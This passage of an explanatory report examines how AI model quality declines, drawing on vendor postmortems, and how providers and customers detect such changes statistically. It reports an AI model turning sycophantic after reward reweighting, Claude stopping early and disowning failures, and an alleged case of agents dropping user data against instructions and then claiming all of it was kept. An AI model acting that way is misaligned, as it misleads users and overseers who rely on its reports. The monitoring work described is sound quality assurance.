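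The March default can't explain what happened in February, and neither can anything else in Anthropic's postmortem, where the earliest fault dates from 4 March. The new way of reasoning, which Anthropic does not regard as a fault, might explain it. Or the work itself may have changed. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and his requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. There is also little data from the good period, about 1,160 edits by the analysis's percentages, against roughly 14,900 from the bad one. Reads per edit were already falling before the supposed decline began, from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second and 5.2 in the third.

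Another measurement, from a small program benvanik wrote, is less reliable than it seems. The program caught Claude when it tried to stop early, asked needlessly for permission or disowned a failure. It intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before, but he wrote it in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the program did not exist yet. A language model wrote the report that gives these figures, and its breakdown of the 173 cases by type adds up to only 149.

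Laurenzo and benvanik were right that something had changed and that reduced reasoning was part of it. To show how much of the decline came from Anthropic's changes, someone would have had to run the same tasks on the February and March versions of the system. Customers cannot easily do this without access to old versions.

### The weights: OpenAI, April 2025

None of Anthropic's six faults came from training. The clearest documented case of a fault that did is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

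In the last phase of training, the model writes answers to sample prompts, reward signals score each answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and made changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

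Changing how signals are weighted can make a system favor flattery without anyone deciding that flattery is good. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74.

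Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked fine. In an A/B test that compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But the model's training had just put more weight on ratings, so a test that relied on ratings was a poor check, since both reward the same flattery. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it on the strength of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

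OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems can block a launch even when the A/B test results look good.

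The average rating would have been a misleading measure of quality here, because the update could pass for an improvement by that measure. It counts as a decline in quality only because OpenAI and many of its users wanted something other than agreement from the model.

### What the faults have in common

The three postmortems give repair dates more often than the dates when someone first recognised the faults. The last column of the table is therefore an upper limit on the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm for it.

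| Fault | Layer | Share affected | First known signal | From change to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | User reports | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | Inference software | Not published | Not stated | 8 days |
| Compiler bug | Inference software | Not published | User reports for Opus 3, not stated for Haiku 3.5 | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
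| Lower reasoning effort | Harness | Claude Code users on the default setting | User reports | 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning | Harness | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | User reports | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | Harness | Claude Code users on three models | A broader evaluation, during an investigation that user reports had started | 4 days |
| Sycophancy | Weights | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | Expert testers, before release | 4 to 5 days |

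Five of the seven faults came from attempts to make answers faster, cheaper or shorter. The corrupted output came from a performance optimisation and the compiler bug from a mathematical shortcut. The other three were the lower effort setting, the deletion of old reasoning and the word limit. This suggests that a change meant to improve efficiency needs a test of quality, even if nobody expects the answers to change. The faults don't support the common suspicion that companies secretly make their models worse when servers are busy, which Anthropic explicitly denies doing.

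Faults took longest to find when several changes overlapped. In both of Anthropic's episodes, each fault affected a different part of the traffic at different times, and the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. OpenAI had just released one large update to everybody, so it knew where to look. Anthropic's brevity instruction also lasted only four days, partly because engineers were already reviewing recent changes when it went out.

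User complaints were more useful than the standing evaluations in most of these cases, but the sample favours that conclusion because a company is most likely to write a postmortem when many people have complained. The public will probably never read about a fault that makes answers slightly worse for everyone without anyone noticing, or one that an internal alarm catches within the hour.

### Declines that nobody has explained

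Later incidents are much less well documented. In May 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the status notices, shows that OpenAI applied a remedy after about eight hours and declared the incident resolved a day later, without naming a cause. On 27 October OpenAI opened another incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The first notice listed three affected parts of the API and again gave no cause.

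In August 2026 some ChatGPT subscribers found more specific evidence in the technical data that accompanies each answer. A user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, had selected GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning, but the data listed the request as resolved to GPT-5.5-mini, and ChatGPT had shown no notice of a switch. The user saw the routing return to normal on 26 August. A subscriber to the $200 plan reported the same mismatch in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* and said that OpenAI's support staff had acknowledged it. He still wanted to know whether the smaller model had written his answers, which the data alone could not prove. Either a routing fault or a deliberate fallback to a weaker model could cause this mismatch.

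Other complaints don't fit the known faults. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, Peter_Jaeger described buggy code and unfinished plans. Another user directed him to Laurenzo's issue, but Cursor has its own harness, so the faults in Claude Code should not have affected it. He may have hit a different fault or had a run of bad luck.

Chance alone can produce many complaints, even when quality has not changed. Suppose one answer in ten is poor and a user sends 20 requests a day. That user will get two poor answers a day on average, but five or more on about 4% of days. Among a million such users, about 43,000 will get that many on any given day. They can also find one another online, where their reports look like independent confirmation.

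A complaint can contain good evidence of a failure but not of a decline in quality. In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, accused Claude of sabotaging his company's code. He had asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check for sabotage by Anthropic's models, which made Gemini more likely to report it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), he then published a timeline from work logs and code history. In Keeper's account, Claude's agents removed members' skin-tone preferences after being told to keep them, and Claude later told staff that every preference was included. If the timeline is accurate, this was a serious failure to follow instructions. The timeline does not show that Anthropic intended the failure, which the company denies, or that an earlier Claude would have done better.

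Companies rarely announce that they looked into a complaint and found nothing, so nobody outside can say what share of complaints is justified. Lack of confirmation is weak evidence against a complaint. For most of August 2025, nobody had confirmed the complaints about Claude, but some of those users' requests were going to the wrong servers. Anthropic began investigating only when the reports had become frequent and persistent. Waiting like this screens out many false alarms, but in that case it delayed detection by weeks.

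## Measuring quality on live systems

Users noticed most of the faults above before the companies' own tests detected them. To find such faults first, a company can measure quality after release in two main ways. It can run the same tasks repeatedly on the production system, or it can have people or a judge model (a language model that grades another system's outputs) grade a sample of real exchanges. Fixed tasks make small changes easier to detect, while real exchanges cover what users actually ask.

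### Fixed tasks

GitHub uses fixed tasks to test Copilot, its coding assistant. In an account written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new to Copilot, GitHub says it has more than 4,000 automated tests. For some of them, engineers modified about 100 working software projects so that each one failed its own tests. The model has to repair the project, and the project's tests show whether the repair worked. GitHub also tests the chat feature with more than 1,000 technical questions. A program grades the simple true-or-false questions, and a judge model, which staff regularly audit, grades the more complex answers. GitHub runs all these tests before major changes and every day on its production models. If the results get worse, staff look for the cause and sometimes change a prompt to restore quality.

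Because the test tasks stay the same, a lower score can't mean that users have started asking harder questions. But the tasks cover only what somebody thought to include. Anthropic's brevity instruction passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tasks revealed the harm. A typical test also starts a new conversation, so it would miss a fault like the one in Claude Code that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. And if a new model passes nearly every task, the set no longer contains the harder work on which that model might decline.

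### How many tasks a company needs

Suppose a change reduces the true pass rate from 80% to 77%, a fall of about the size Anthropic eventually found. A company tests the old version on one random set of tasks and the new version on another. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real fall (the power). The number of tasks it needs for each version is

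n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The products in the second bracket are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result under each version. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a smaller fall takes many more tasks. A fall of 1.5 points would take about 11,500 tasks per version.

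Much of this noise comes from luck in which tasks end up in which set. The company can remove it by running the same tasks on both versions and looking at each task separately. If 10% of the tasks change outcome, the calculation becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870.

The table shows a typical result with 870 tasks.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 639 | 57 |
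| Old version fails | 30 | 144 |

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the test for such tables in 1947. It leaves out the 783 tasks with the same outcome under both versions, because they don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 87 tasks would be as likely to change from pass to fail as from fail to pass. A split at least as uneven as 57 to 30, in either direction, would then happen only about 0.5% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that the new version is worse. To run this test, the company has to store the result of every task, since the overall pass rates don't show which tasks changed.

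The reduction in tasks from pairing depends on the share of tasks that change outcome, assumed here to be 10%. If 20% did, the company would need about 1,740 tasks. If every task had the same 80% chance of success on each run, about a third would change outcome, and pairing would not reduce the number needed. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so pairing usually helps. A company can measure how many of its own tasks change outcome by running an unchanged system on them twice.

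A company that cares only about declines can use a one-sided test, which reduces the two requirements to about 2,300 and 690. With the two-sided test, a company that runs 500 tasks a night has only a 56% chance of detecting a 3-point fall on any one night, even with pairing and 10% of outcomes changing.

### Small losses in compressed models

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a one-sided version of McNemar's test to look for small losses in quality in models that had been made cheaper to run, mostly by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They tested versions of Mistral Small 3.1 and of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on 25,282 questions from six public benchmarks (20,282 for the larger Llama).

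They first ran the smaller Llama again unchanged, then with different inference software, on one chip instead of eight, and on an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed because tiny rounding errors add up differently, although in theory none of this should change an answer when the model always chooses the most probable token. The changes went both ways, and in the plain rerun 163 answers went from right to wrong while 168 went from wrong to right. The test rightly flagged none of the four runs.

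With all the questions pooled, the smallest drop that the test flagged was 0.29 percentage points, in the larger Llama when the software stored the model's calculations for earlier tokens in 8 bits instead of 16. The 8-bit version got 453 questions wrong that the 16-bit version got right, and the reverse happened on 395. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur 2.5% of the time. Without pairing the results by question, the test would have missed the drop, because the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.49 points instead of 0.14.

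The data barely support this result. Kübler and colleagues tested 13 altered versions in their main experiments, so one result at the 2.5% level could easily be chance. They also count a model as worse if any of three calculations gives a probability below 5%, which can push the false alarm rate above 5%. The first calculation pools all the questions, the second uses the largest drop on a single benchmark, and the third combines the benchmarks' separate probabilities. The third gave 7.6% for the 0.29-point drop. The drop is still believable, because the same change lowered the smaller Llama's score by 0.79 points, with a probability of about 1 in 59,000.

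Calculations that treat each benchmark separately can find losses that an overall average hides. An 8-bit version of the smaller Llama fell by only 0.11 points overall, too little for the pooled calculation to flag. Both separate calculations flagged it, mainly because it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The tests can also reveal software faults. The 4-bit version of the larger Llama scored 18% instead of 57%, but the drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked it with different inference software, which suggested a bug in the original software.

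Testing every question daily is expensive, so Kübler and colleagues looked for questions they could leave out. They ran the smaller Llama ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On 5,604 questions the result never changed. Leaving these out nearly halved the set, but the remaining questions still included 86% of the results that changed under 4-bit quantization. A provider should probably keep some of the easy questions anyway, since a serious fault such as Anthropic's corrupted output can make a model fail questions it normally gets right every time.

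Production systems usually draw tokens at random, which adds noise to quality measurements. Running each task several times reduces this noise, but the company must average each task's runs before comparing versions. Counting ten runs of one question as ten questions would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Kübler and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open model, 24 times per question. They clearly detected a drop in its score from 65.6% to 58.6% when they reduced the amount of text it could handle from 128,000 tokens to 32,000.

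### Grading real traffic

Users send different requests every day, so live traffic rarely allows a comparison of the same requests before and after a change. Without such pairs, detecting a 3-point fall in the success rate takes about 2,900 graded exchanges from before the change and 2,900 from after it, even if the grades are perfect. The mix of requests can also change. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If the share of hard requests rises from 33% to 43%, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 77% even though the model has not changed. Comparing results within each type of request helps if the types are narrow enough.

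Real requests rarely come with a correct answer, so the responses have to be graded. People are too slow to grade more than a small sample, so many companies use a judge model for the rest. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix combines the two. In the experiments, a model wrote short messages telling members why they might like a film or series, and judge models checked hundreds of thousands of messages a week. The system revised a rejected message up to three times and dropped it if it still failed. Members therefore saw only messages that had passed, so the pass rate of those messages could not reveal the judges' mistakes.

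To find the mistakes, Netflix samples about 300 messages each week, with extra weight on new titles. The sample includes messages that passed at once, passed after revision or were dropped by the system. At least three people grade each message, and the majority decides the correct grade. Netflix measures how well the judge and each person agree with the majority, and gets an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the people's average. For example, if three people score 95%, 90% and 85%, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so a judge score below 80% triggers an alert.

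This rule allows for weeks when the messages are hard to grade, but three people give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and a week of unusual disagreement can lower the threshold a lot. The judges never fell below the threshold during a five-week test on tens of millions of members, so Netflix has not yet seen how well the alert works on a real decline.

In the weekly reading, reviewers also found comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and messages that met every essential criterion but were confusing. These problems did not necessarily change the agreement scores, because the fault was in the criteria. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix rewrites the guidelines that both the people and the judges use.

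Grading real traffic can also miss faults. The sample may contain too few examples of a rare fault, and it excludes customers whose exchanges the provider does not keep. A grader who sees only the exchange may approve code that later fails on the customer's machine.

### How judge models err

Even random mistakes by a judge make a decline harder to detect. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. When the true share of good answers falls from 80% to 77%, the judge's pass rate falls from 76% to 73.9%. The measured fall is 2.1 points instead of 3, so detecting it takes about 6,700 exchanges in each period instead of 2,900.

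High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but detects no bad answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible improvement over chance. For this judge, kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90), or zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models on several sets of graded answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set, the judges' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than their kappa. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Even the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.51.

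Repeating a judgment doesn't solve the problem either. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again but were strongly influenced by which of two answers came first. A company can reduce this error by running each comparison in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie. Grading one answer at a time avoids this error but not several others.

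Researchers disagree about whether language models used as judges still prefer long answers. Using a single set of grading instructions, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues had also tested the Llama and Gemini models.

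Soumik's test isolates length better, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also differ in quality. With only 50 pairs, chance could explain the result for Claude, but not easily the results for Llama and Gemini Pro. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reports that some such judges strongly favour wordier answers with the same meaning. Soumik found an even larger preference for formatting such as headings and bullet points, from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the content was identical. Two people who graded 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

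In monitoring, a harmless change of style can therefore look like a change in quality. If a new system prompt tells a chat assistant to write plain paragraphs, the judge's scores may fall even though users get the same information. Scores may also rise if an update adds padding.

**Wording of the instructions.** When Soumik told Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse the answers step by step before deciding, its agreement with people rose by 7.3 points on 400 comparisons. That is more than twice the fall that the company in the earlier example was trying to detect, so changing a judge's instructions mid-series can make old and new scores incomparable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded without changing the meaning. According to Soumik, eight of the nine judges tested in *JudgeSense*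 tended to always pick the first answer in paired comparisons. A judge that did so every time would be perfectly consistent under any wording, but its verdicts would be useless.

**Changes to the judge.** *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a judge model is often a service from an AI company, which can update it without notice. An update can change the grades substantially even when the instructions stay the same. In a test described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 graded the same machine-learning research proposals. Switching from 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly distinguish good proposals from bad.

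A newer judge is not reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax models and found no statistically reliable improvement from one to the next. A company can freeze the version of its judge if the provider allows it, or check whether the judge has changed by regularly re-scoring an anchor set, a fixed set of items with known grades.

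Even a frozen judge can come to agree less with the people whose standards it is supposed to apply, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift." This can happen when users start sending kinds of requests that nobody considered when writing the judge's instructions. Because of this risk, Netflix gives new titles extra weight in its weekly sample.

### When an easy measure moves the wrong way

A model's stability is how similar its answers are when it gets the same request several times. Şenol (2026) found in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* that stability can rise while accuracy collapses, so a monitor that watches for falling stability can miss a loss of accuracy. Stability is appealing as a measure because a program can compute it from the responses alone, whereas correct answers are scarce and judges make mistakes. A confused model might also be expected to give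 varied answers.

He wrote a program to generate conversations of 100 turns about things such as budgets and warehouse stock. In each turn, the user reports events, such as a delivery of 40 crates, and asks a question whose answer depends on everything so far. The program keeps its own record, so it knows the correct answer at every turn. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each went through 30 of these conversations. For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also collected repeated answers to measure stability, by comparing the wording of three responses to the same request. These are its average scores:

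| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Coherence measures whether successive steps of the reasoning contradict each other, and consistency measures whether the repeated answers agree. Both fell much less than accuracy, and consistency even rose for a while between turns 6 and 15, when accuracy was halving. The likely reason is that once a wrong stock figure is in the conversation, the model keeps calculating from it, and the repeated answers resemble one another because they all start from the same mistake.

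Even in conversations where the difficulty stayed low throughout, the three models' accuracy after turn 20 was only 0.10 to 0.14. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, it was 0.82 to 0.86. This doesn't prove that the models' own earlier replies caused the collapse, because the summary was also shorter and the models no longer had to track the state themselves. In his separate experiment with 48 short maths problems, removing only the earlier replies raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90%.

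The three models are small or old by current standards, and the size of the collapse may not carry over to newer ones. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, in the experiment's intended range. The tasks also involve exact bookkeeping, which is only a small part of what people ask chat assistants to do. But the experiment exposes a mistake in reasoning that does not depend on the model's age. Agreement among repeated answers does not show that they are correct, because they can all contain the same error.

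Even when the correct answers are known, a single conversation provides too little data to detect a modest fall in accuracy. Şenol calculates that for a model with 80% accuracy, an average over 20 turns can reliably detect only a fall of about 24 percentage points or more (one-sided test, 5% significance, 80% power). Pooling 18 conversations at the same turn lowers this threshold to about 5 points. A provider could therefore include many long conversations with known answers in its fixed tasks and plot accuracy by turn. For live traffic, Şenol suggests resending a question without the earlier history, or with a verified record, and comparing the two answers, though he has not yet tested this as a monitor.

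## Detecting a changed model from outside

An outside customer has only its own requests and the model's replies to judge whether a model has changed. A well-known attempt to do this in 2023 shows how easily a change can be mistaken for a decline in quality.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

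Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers instead. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in Chen and colleagues' paper showed a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from a long and expensive first round of training, while cheaper fine-tuning afterwards affects how it responds to a given prompt. The paper's coding test had a similar flaw. The June version added text around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure because the output would not run with the extra text included.

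In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. They report that the March version got 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right. The result for composites is much better than Narayanan and Kapoor found, probably because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half should have been even.

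The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from the missing reasoning. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts could still bring out the ability, though their original reply includes no prompt that restored the March score. They also accepted that a customer whose prompts stop working suffers much the same harm whether or not the model still has the ability.

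On other tasks, GPT-4 improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required combining several facts, and dropped from 83.6% to 35.2% on another kind of number puzzle. Whether the June version was worse therefore depended on what the customer used it for. Customers could know that the model had changed because OpenAI offered the two versions separately, but a change is harder to detect when the model's name stays the same.

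### Configuration codes

One clue is the server configuration code that some APIs return, which OpenAI calls a system fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names over two months, using one prompt and keeping every setting fixed. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses for its name. Even dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version, returned dozens of different codes.

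OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code may only mean that a different server answered. A customer who treated every new code as a new model would get frequent false alarms. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API. Customers therefore have to test the model's behaviour.

### Comparing samples of output

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an API with reference answers. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the customer can run a copy to produce the reference answers. For a closed model, the customer can use earlier answers from the same API. This comparison can reveal a change since then, but not whether the API was serving the right model in the first place.

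The test measures whether answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers red 70% of the time and blue 30%, while the API answers red 40% and blue 60%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two API answers match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The distance between the two sources, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

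0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

If both sources had the same probabilities, the distance would be zero. Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the test reports a difference.

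In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source. It could also detect fine-tuning on code from the way a model continued Wikipedia passages, so a customer can choose prompts without first guessing which skill has changed.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, covering four of Meta's Llama models and nine providers. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. At the 1% significance level used, chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 on average. The test could not identify the cause, which might have been quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. Liang,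 a co-author, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

Later researchers have compared other features of the output. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to a model's choice of tools, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares embeddings of answers and accumulates evidence over time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks the API's tokens by the probabilities a reference model gives them. The test needs a local copy of the model, so customers can't use it on closed models.

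### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Comparing hundreds of answers every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) shorten the request to the letter "x" and the answer to one token. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at that position, which contain far more information than the token alone.

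Token log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, because servers group requests differently and use different chips. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several replies. Suppose the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 last week and are −0.62, −1.45 and −2.33 today. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, which average 0.10. Repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two sets shows how often chance produces an average difference that large.

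To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
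| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is very large, but the lead of log-probabilities over the algebra questions in accuracy is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Log-probabilities have a clear advantage when the change is small. They reliably revealed the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of about one in 16, and Model Equality Testing about half.

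The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule limits false alarms from thousands of tests, but it probably misses small changes. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

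Much of that imbalance comes from the choice of endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together accounted for only a fifth of the endpoints and a quarter of the monitoring time. Their endpoints changed about 0.3 times a year, compared with 1.1 times for the other seven providers, which mostly serve open-weight models. Open-weight endpoints therefore still seem to have changed about four times as often.

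Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of these was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later collected 129 different configuration codes. The two studies covered separate periods, but the contrast suggests that many of those codes don't correspond to any noticeable change in the model.

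Most customers cannot use this method because their API does not return log-probabilities. When the researchers checked the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% returned them. Because the method checks only the first token, it can also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a change in length.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the text of the replies alone. They use "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

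The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likelier tokens. The model gives every token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to the score divided by the temperature. If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. If a small update then raises one score by 0.01, that token's share rises only to 50.25% at temperature 1, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. A prompt for which one token scores clearly higher than the rest is no use at low temperature, because that token still has the highest score after a small update.

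Rounding can produce exact ties between scores that should be almost impossible in theory, and small fluctuations on the servers can tip a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. If a prompt has an even tie, three replies will be identical by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens with all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

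This method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The next best method that uses only text, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much.

The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two others may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no outside confirmation. The 131 endpoints were fairly cheap, so the results may not apply to the leading companies' most expensive models.

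Chauvin and colleagues mention Anthropic's 2025 routing fault as a reason to monitor APIs from outside, but their method could easily have missed the fault's early stage. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers at random, all 15 daily test requests would have reached the right servers on 89% of days. Testing an API also can't detect a fault in another product's harness, such as those that affected Claude Code in 2026.

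### Checking a reseller

Some customers buy access to a model from a reseller, which passes their requests to the company that runs it. A dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this substitution.

This method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model tends to give certain answers more often, and these differ between models. The method first sends five such prompts to a trusted source of each model, 1,000 times each, and records how often each answer appears. Checking a reseller then takes 50 replies per prompt, or 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs were calculated.

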